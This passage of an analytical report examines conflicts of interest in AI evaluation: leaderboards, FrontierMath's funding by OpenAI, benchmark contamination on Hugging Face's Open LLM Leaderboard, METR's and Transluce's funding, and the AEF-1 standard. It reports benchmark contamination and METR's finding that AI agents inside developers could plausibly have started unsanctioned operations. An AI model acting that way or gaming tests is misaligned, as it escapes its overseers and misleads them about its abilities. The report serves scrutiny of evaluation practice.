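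Scale's largest outside shareholder, Meta, could therefore benefit if Scale ranked Meta's models higher or OpenAI's or Google's lower. Scale could also sell a developer training data that resembles its own test questions, even if its sales staff and test writers never spoke to each other. There appears to be no documented case of Scale favouring Meta on a leaderboard. But readers have to trust Scale's internal separation much more than Arena's, because no known Arena shareholder competes for first place.

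Some leaderboards cannot earn enough from AI developers to survive. Yupp, founded in 2024, let people use many models for free and sold evaluations based on their choices. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI laboratories, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it would shut down because it could not find a strong enough market. Its closure left readers with one fewer independent ranking to check Arena's against. It also suggests that a small leaderboard would find it hard to refuse a large customer, since it might not survive losing that customer.

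### FrontierMath: one developer owned the test

AI companies can also fund the test questions themselves, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath, a benchmark used to rate its models. Epoch AI wanted mathematics problems that would take specialists hours or days, and needed funding to pay the mathematicians who wrote them. After approaching several possible funders, it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI states that OpenAI owns them and has the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set of 50.

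Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024. It stressed that the problems were new and unpublished, so models could not have learned the answers in training. The first version of its paper did not mention OpenAI's funding. Contributors had received roughly $300 to $1,000. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI laboratory was providing money, but many did not know that OpenAI would see their problems.

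On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's support until that day. In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the online forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about it, and the story spread. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented an earlier disclosure.

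The restriction covered both the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI called its lack of openness a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder. It promised to tell contributors to later projects from the start who was paying, who would see their work and how it would be used. This addresses the complaint of the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help OpenAI. It would also let readers consider the developer's access when judging a score.

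OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems it could access. An OpenAI employee stated that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The timing somewhat supports this, because work on the problems seems to have begun only around September, a few months before the o3 announcement. But OpenAI ran the test itself while it had the answers, and *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Romer, quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, admitting that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% score.

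Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December score does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had allowed the model more computation, the released model was a different version, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. Still, for four months the only published score came from OpenAI, which owned the test.

### What a held-out set repairs

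Epoch AI's remedy was to set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. If a model had memorised the other solutions, it should do much worse on these 50. The set was still unfinished in January 2025, so Epoch AI could not have used it to confirm the December result at the time.

A test on 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Its score on the other 50 would have to fall to about 12% before the gap was twice its standard error. If a developer gained five points from having the solutions, the test would almost certainly miss it.

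A developer can gain that much without training on any answers. Suppose OpenAI used the 250 problems to choose among ten equally good versions of a model. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average, for the same reason that the best of several private variants does well on Arena. The held-out set would give an unbiased score for the chosen version, but with a margin of error of about 12 points.

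OpenAI also has the text of the 50 held-out problems, though not the solutions, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. Even if Epoch AI had kept the text secret, testing a model on the developer's own servers would have revealed it, because the model has to receive a question to answer it. A held-out set therefore becomes less reliable with use unless the developer promises not to keep the questions and somebody can check that promise.

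OpenAI also still has a better chance to prepare than its competitors, even if Epoch AI marks every company's answers identically. OpenAI knows the style and subjects of the problems in detail, while other developers know them mainly from a few published examples. Giving all developers the same access, or none, would solve this, but the company that paid for the questions would then get less for its money.

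Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields that appeared in January 2025, did not give any developer its questions before the others. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI organised it and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. They published 2,500 questions, which all developers can now study, and kept a private set to check whether developers had trained on the public ones.

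The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it. This made the exam hard, but it also lowered the first scores of the models used in the screening, compared with equally good models that were not used. Custody of the private questions is a separate problem. When the exam appeared, Scale supplied many competing developers. Five months later, with the exam unchanged, Meta owned almost half of Scale.

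## Open-source leaderboards: what public code and data prevent

When test questions are secret, readers must trust whoever holds them. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weights language models from 2023 until March 2025, instead let outsiders read the questions, the testing software and the models' answers. Nobody paid for a score. Some developers still inflated their results, and the software contained serious errors, but outsiders found many of these problems by reading the files.

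### One test setup for every model

A research team at Hugging Face built the board after failing to reproduce the scores in published papers, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers had often used whatever prompts suited their own models. Clémentine Fourrier, the board's lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's 2024 interview *Benchmarks 201* that changing the layout of the prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved scores by 30 points out of 100.

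The leaderboard took that choice away from developers. Anyone could submit a model whose parameters they had published. Hugging Face then tested it on its own computers with the Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. It tested every model on the same questions in the same order, with the same version of the software.

The formula for the overall score was public too. In June 2024 Hugging Face launched a second version of the board, which rescaled each test so that random guessing earned nothing:

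rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, by 26 to 25. If each test is rescaled so that chance or below counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, B leads by 5 to 2. An operator could choose the formula that favours a particular model, but any reader could use the public scores to calculate the ranking both ways.

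Hugging Face paid for the computing and ran the tests at the lowest priority on its research cluster, using otherwise idle capacity. At public rental prices of about $100 an hour, testing a model with 7 billion parameters would have cost around $200, and one with 70 billion around $2,000. Fourrier called the board a gift to the community. Developers weren't paying for the tests, so they had no funding to withhold, but they still cared a great deal about their rank. Some startups wrote to thank the team because a high position had helped them raise money.

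Free testing created a queue, so Hugging Face had to decide which models to test first. It originally tested them in order of submission. In the second version of the leaderboard, it prioritized models with the most user votes and those on a "maintainer's choice" list that staff and users picked by hand. Public code cannot show why they picked a model for that list.

### The MATH-Hard correction

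MATH-Hard, one of the six tests in the second version, consisted of 1,324 difficult school competition problems. A model had to end its response with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The software extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct answer.

In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why a model by the Chinese company Alibaba had done so badly. The post quoted a Reddit user who had read the model's raw answers and found correct ones marked as invalid. A maintainer replied that the model had ignored the required format, and that good models should be able to follow examples. ChuckMcSneed raised the same problem in October in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. The maintainers again defended the format rule but said they were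 considering loosening it.

The maintainers had a reasonable argument, since many users need answers in an exact format. But the board presented the result as a mathematics score, and even when a model worded its answer as instructed, the software could fail to recognise that 0.333333 matched 1/3, or misread an interval or a matrix.

Hugging Face replaced the software in February 2025, which led to the 4.66-point average rise and the jumps of more than 200 places mentioned earlier. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), models gained 61 correct answers on average. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old software could not read. The old rule was neutral, but it had lowered some developers' scores far more than others'. The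 top four models in the overall ranking kept their places.

Outsiders needed the published answers to find this fault, because a low score alone could have meant that the Qwen model was bad at mathematics. The correction still came almost five months after the September report, because the maintainers first had to accept that their rule was a problem.

The open files also helped a maintainer respond to a suspicion of favouritism. SandInTheDunes believed that Hugging Face had already corrected the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 and asked for the same treatment for Qwen. The maintainer denied this and pointed to the published answers, where Llama also had zeros for ignoring the format. Later, however, MaziyarPanahi noticed in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the leaderboard gave a Llama model 31% while its detailed file showed a much lower score. The maintainers explained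 that Meta had helped them find a parsing fault and that they had updated every model's score but forgotten to update the detailed files. Anyone using those files to check for favouritism could have reached the wrong conclusion.

According to a maintainer in *About GSM8K Scores* (Weyaxi), users also found a bug that had lowered about 150 models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems.

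### Training on the test

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. If a model can solve a share a of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random share m, its score will be

a + m × (1 − a)

A model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them will score about 70%. Developers can cause this by accident. Popular training sets, for example, contained questions from the GSM8K benchmark.

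On the Open LLM Leaderboard, model merging spread contamination. A merge combines the parameters of existing models and needs very little computing, so hobbyists could mix several high-ranking models and submit the result. If one of the originals had trained on test questions, its advantage could pass to the merge, and then to merges of that merge. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, by rishiraj, described how people had built many models from Marcoroni-7B-v3, which users suspected of contamination. Marcoroni-7B-v3 disappeared from Hugging Face, but the models built from it stayed on the leaderboard.

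MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, traced the ancestry of the best models with 7 billion parameters. Every one that ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, mostly through one ancestor whose developer had admitted the problem. A maintainer then flagged the models on the list.

This investigation depended on developers saying what they had used. The maintainers admitted they had no good way to make people declare their training data or parent models. Developers who disclosed this information therefore risked a flag that they could have avoided by withholding it. On the second version, fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some people were passing off merges as models they had trained themselves.

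Hugging Face also had a conflict of interest, because it decided which models to flag while its own data and models were under suspicion. In the discussion that rishiraj started, one participant alleged that a training set published by Hugging Face was contaminated, and another comment raised similar doubts about its Zephyr model. The discussion did not settle either allegation.

Fblgit, whose own models had drawn suspicion, argued that applying flags consistently would mean flagging every model in the top 50, and that Hugging Face should replace the test instead. The leaderboard's second version did drop GSM8K. Some models' rankings changed by as many as 50 places between versions, and Latent Space considers overfitting or contamination the most likely reason. But the new tests also measured different skills, so the changes are only rough evidence of how much cheating or accidental leakage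 had occurred.

### Public questions, secret questions and compromises

Publishing test questions lets outsiders find faults like the one in MATH-Hard, but the questions also end up in training data. Keeping them secret makes them harder to train on, but outsiders then cannot check whether the holder has marked answers correctly or shown the questions to a favoured developer. Commercial evaluators have often kept their tests secret. Vals.AI, for instance, built private tests for finance and law, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also lists test sets at risk of contamination among what evaluators may need to withhold.

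Whoever holds a secret test will be asked to share it. Fourrier helped create GAIA, an AI agent test with hidden answers. Institutions from certain countries asked her team for the answers, saying they wanted them for internal tests. The team refused, but leaderboard readers would have no way of knowing if another operator had agreed.

A large enough set of new questions can reveal contamination. If a model scores 70% on 1,000 public questions but can really solve only 60%, it should score about 60% on new questions of equal difficulty. With 500 new questions, the margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, so a 10-point drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 new questions, as in FrontierMath's held-out set, the same drop could be due to chance.

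*LiveBench* regularly adds new questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. Software marks the answers against known solutions. A model cannot have memorised a question about an event that happened after its training. But the operator has to make new choices with every update, and a score from March may not be comparable with one from September if the questions have become harder.

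Operators can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Changing even one character produces a different code. An operator could publish the hash in January, test models in February and release the questions in July. Anyone could then recalculate the code and confirm that the operator had not changed the questions after seeing the results. The hash would not show whether a developer had received the questions before the tests. The July release would let outsiders look for marking errors, though by then buyers would have relied on the scores for five months.

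| Method | What it helps prevent | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Hidden errors in the questions or marking | Developers not to train on them |
| Secret questions | Training on the test | The holder to mark fairly and share with nobody |
| Refreshed questions | Gains from memorising old questions | The operator to keep each set fair and equally difficult |
| Published hash | Changing questions after seeing the results | The operator not to leak them beforehand |
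| Delayed release | Errors staying hidden permanently | The scores, until the release |

Encryption offers weaker protection. The makers of MTOB, a translation test, encrypted its data to keep it out of training sets. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* points out that the data is hard to contain once anyone shares an unencrypted copy.

### What replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face stopped taking submissions to its leaderboard on 13 March 2025, when the second version listed 4,576 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the makers considered the leaderboard obsolete because models were getting better at reasoning and at acting as agents, which its six tests did not measure. The results remained public, and the paper analyzes them. Researchers would have had much less to work with if a company had closed a leaderboard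 and kept its data secret.

Tests with private questions were also becoming less useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to rank them reliably. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and still 42.9% for those less than two years old.

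The day after the closure, burtenshaw posted a list of specialised leaderboards on Hugging Face's site and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than depending on one company. One user replied that these boards mostly covered the big providers' models, and that independent developers had lost the place to compare their own.

In February 2026 Hugging Face launched a partial replacement, Community Evals, which collects scores instead of running every test itself. The maker of a benchmark publishes the instructions for running it, developers store their scores alongside their models, and a leaderboard on the benchmark's page gathers the scores automatically. Any user can submit a score for any model, and the site labels it as a community result. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the system records who added or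 changed each score. Hugging Face still decides which benchmarks join its official shortlist, and its documentation, *Evaluation Results*, labels the system a work in progress.

Community Evals lets developers hide results for their own models, which they could not do on the old board. If a developer reports 80% and an outsider measures 74%, the developer can hide the lower figure. A careful reader might find it in the history, but most people look only at the leaderboard. A "verified" badge for reproducible results helps somewhat. Hugging Face concedes in *Community Evals* (2026) that the system will not stop developers from training on test questions. The system is meant to show who tested what, when and how.

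### MLPerf and review by competitors

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, also relies on results that participants produce themselves, but competitors examine each other's submissions before publication. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium that runs MLPerf, gets much of its funding from member companies, including chipmakers whose products compete in the tests. Members' engineers also help write the rules. These ties would be alarming in an ordinary evaluator, but MLPerf's participants have opposing interests and can watch one another.

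*Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* notes that, depending on the category, submitters must supply a description of their system, their code, the scripts for running it and logs of the results. A rival chipmaker's engineers who review this material can spot tricks that a general auditor might miss, such as skipping part of a calculation or using less precise arithmetic than the rules allow. They also have a commercial reason to look. Their scrutiny raises p, the chance of discovery, in the earlier formula for when a tilt is worthwhile.

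Peer review works less well when most of the reviewers benefit from the same rule. Suppose seven of ten companies make similar chips and the other three have a new design. The seven could choose test tasks that suit their chips and then apply the rules fairly, but the choice of tasks would already have put the other three at a losing disadvantage. Large companies can also afford more engineers to tune their own entries and look for faults in other companies' entries, while a startup may struggle to answer objections in time. Reviewers also cannot examine bad results that companies never submit.

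### Comparing models with services

In June 2026 Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained that AI rankings compare single open models with closed services, which may route requests between several models. Others replied that the service is what users buy.

Routing questions between models could raise a company's score substantially. For example, a company might have one model that scores 90 on coding and 50 on mathematics, and another that scores 50 on coding and 90 on mathematics. Each model averages 70, but a service that always sends a question to the better one averages 90. An open model that scores 75 on both tests beats either of the company's models but loses to the service by 15 points.

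The reply is convincing for a buyer choosing between finished products, since the buyer would get the better answers. Delangue's objection is stronger when people use the same ranking to decide whether open developers have fallen behind in building models. A leaderboard also puts open developers at a disadvantage if it requires them to enter one model at a time but accepts closed services without checking whether they combine several models.

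Hugging Face has an interest in making open models look good because it hosts them and sells related services, including public storage from $12 per terabyte a month, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The Open LLM Leaderboard also drew more than two million visitors in about ten months to a site full of open models. This interest does not make the complaint wrong. A leaderboard could address it without taking Hugging Face's side by labelling each entry as a model or a service and letting open developers submit combinations of models too.

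## Non-profit evaluators: donors, staff ties and access

Outsiders found errors on the Open LLM Leaderboard because Hugging Face had published the questions, the code and the models' answers. They cannot check how well a company monitors its unreleased models, or how much those models speed up its research, unless the company gives them access. Several leading developers have given access to METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

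An evaluator that charges no fees has no fee income to lose by publishing a bad result. But it still depends on the company it evaluates for future access, and on donors who may own shares in that company. Its staff may also have worked there or hope to.

### Who pays METR and Transluce

METR's income comes mainly from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

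METR accepts what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. Free tokens for testing a model are hard to object to, because no test can run without tokens. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, where they replace money it would otherwise have to raise.

Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, relies more on disclosing funding than on refusing it. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees, and even payment by developers for evaluations, as long as Transluce discloses them. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It received nothing from the companies themselves and has not yet carried out a paid evaluation.

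| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI developers | None accepted | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refused | Allowed; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free tokens or computing | Accepted | Allowed; disclosed in the research that uses them |
| Staff with conflicts of interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it |

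Suppose a harsh report on Anthropic or OpenAI led that company's employees to cut their donations to Transluce by a quarter. Transluce would lose 8% of its revenue if the report were on Anthropic but only 1.5% if it were on OpenAI, so it has more reason to go easy on Anthropic. A harsh report could also increase donations, since employees may give to an AI watchdog because they want somebody to watch their employer. Whatever donors think of the report, a fall in their company's value would leave them with less to give, to the extent that their holdings are shares in it.

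The 38% also leaves out some donors with similar interests. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. For example, an engineer who left Anthropic in January with $20 million in shares and gave $1 million in March would not count, nor would an investor who had never worked there. METR's ban likewise covers employees but not investors.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces a funding link between METR and investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects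 that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

### Access on the company's terms

METR has given a frank account of how access affects an evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and answered questions about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

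The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but to pass the name-swap test, METR would also have to leave out an equally weak claim about a company whose cooperation it did not need. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although readers usually want comparisons from an aggregator.

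Any company could also leave the project without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. This could produce the same bias as ratings shopping. If five companies joined and one left after reading an alarming private report about itself, the public report would cover only the other four, and readers would not know that a fifth had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the rule would have kept such a departure from public view.

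METR's later agreements with Anthropic gave the company different powers over different reports. In October 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about misalignment, the risk that models act on goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Four days later METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had been free to edit that summary.

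| METR's report | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at four developers, May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently | METR removed some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions; minor edits after feedback |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
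| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |

Anthropic had a veto over the October review and redacted nothing, so the contract alone evidently does not determine how much a company removes. However, readers can see that review only because Anthropic did not use its veto.

The acceleration assessment was the most ambitious of the four. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

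Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't tell from the table whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the missing evidence. They have to rely more on METR's judgement when a company redacts more, which makes METR's own ties more important.

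### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have written their own rules for such ties. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for evaluations by independent third parties.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer that owned an evaluator would breach this rule. Paying for an evaluation does not alone seem to count as control, since Transluce allows paid evaluations under a policy it designed to be consistent with the standard.

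Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's policy also rules out any funding that would give a funder control over its publications or prevent Transluce from pursuing a line of research.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any shares in the evaluator that the provider's competitors own. The checklist has specific questions about these duties, including whether anybody working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or its direct competitors.

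By September 2026 several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should meet the minimum standard of independence described earlier, including full editorial control, and AI companies should not own or govern them.
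2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time.
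4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that would continue after such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of Transluce, Artificial Analysis and other evaluators that could benefit from more demand for evaluations. All signed in a personal capacity.

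Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from the acceleration assessment was wider than the third condition would allow. The outcome might have been much the same under the letter's terms, though, because a company could probably describe most information that would help its competitors as intellectual property.

### The revolving door and the gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's twelve members are independent. He maps the connections between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and a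 charitable funder. A METR board member used to advise Transluce.

The map shows ties, but it does not show that any of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can reasonably trust such a system, and he asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors' charities had produced the evaluators of oil companies. He takes his test from METR's own conflict policy, under which staff should consider whether full details of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

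His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), goes through the text of AEF-1 and lists five gaps.

The checklist covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, so it leaves out a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or a pending offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not include the earlier job.

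In a more serious case, one of the evaluators on METR's acceleration assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source, so the talks were not secret despite the weak question. But disclosure did not remove the incentive, and one person can do a large share of the work in a team equal to two and a half full-time people.

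Section 2.2 covers only control by the company under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching it, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, but there is no evidence that it controls the company or still holds the stake.

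American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum's letter also goes further than AEF-1 by stating that AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which would exclude control by a competitor.

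**Family and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares that belong to an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical company founder who gives his shares to his sister and then starts an organisation that evaluates the company. No question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts arguably would, but an evaluator who preferred not to mention the shares could easily answer only the specific questions.

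**Future access.** The founder in the example also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical. METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* confirms that such worries can affect an evaluator's decisions. A checklist can do little about this, because nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back. The letter's ban on retaliation is a better response, but the two protections it specifies concern lawsuits and funding, so a company could still let an agreement expire and give another reason.

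An investor in an AI developer can fund an evaluator through a charity, and AEF-1 does not require the evaluator to disclose the investment. This is the same gap as in Transluce's 38%. It would be fairly easy to close, for example by asking every donor who provides more than 5% of an evaluator's income to declare any shares in AI developers.

Most of these gaps concern disclosure, and the medical rules show that such disclosures are ordinary elsewhere. Medicine also offers evidence that the ties matter. Bak-Coleman links to a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, of studies of drugs and devices. The review found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can help its product without falsifying anything, for instance by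 comparing it with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

Some AI evaluations resemble company-sponsored drug studies more than others. Drug companies often have a say in the design and publication of the studies they sponsor, while Transluce does not accept donations that give donors such a say. A developer that controls what an evaluator may see and publish is more like a drug sponsor, even if it doesn't pay the evaluator.

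### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "such as METR" employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejected the comparison the same month. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

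Gyges also considers METR far too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks, which may be enough to examine a specific claim in depth but is far too little to supervise a company.

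METR's published criticism of Anthropic is the best reply to the charge of capture. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

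These findings are evidence that METR does more than approve what Anthropic writes. They are weaker evidence that METR is neutral, because outsiders cannot see which criticisms it softened or dropped. METR also agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was not necessarily bad news for Anthropic either, since its value depends on rapid progress.

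Defenders can also argue that few people understand how developers train and monitor their best models, and that many of these people have worked for a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise as well as independence, which it defines as holding no shares in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. If AEF-1 barred anyone who had worked for any developer in the previous four years, it would now exclude everyone who had done so since December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. This is a good argument against a ban, but not against a four-year disclosure rule like PNAS's, which excludes nobody.

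Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they have to guess by how much. Someone who knows that Anthropic employees provide 32% of Transluce's revenue still cannot tell whether to adjust its findings about Anthropic, or in which direction. Publishing the evidence would help more, because readers could then judge the finding itself. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator who cannot show the evidence is asking the public to trust an opaque judgement.

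The remaining defence of a conflicted evaluator is that the realistic alternative may be no evaluator. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's word on how fast its research was accelerating. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

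## Incident databases: which events are recorded and how

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. Incident databases largely avoid this problem because they do not need a company's permission to record a harm that has already appeared in a newspaper or a court case. They depend instead on what journalists, lawyers and officials publish. Editors or software then determine which reports describe an incident, how many separate incidents the reports cover, and which companies to name.

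Researchers often draw on three public databases. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, and software compiles the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the news. The AIAAIC Repository, whose name stands for "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies", has the broadest scope.

### From a court filing to Incident 1558

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. The AI Incident Database recorded it as Incident 1558, and Atherton and McGregor use it as an example in their guide for editors.

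A record starts with a source document, known in the database as a report, which anyone can submit. To open a new record, editors prefer a primary public document; their second choice is a free-to-read independent article. They keep the source's wording but write the record's title and description themselves.

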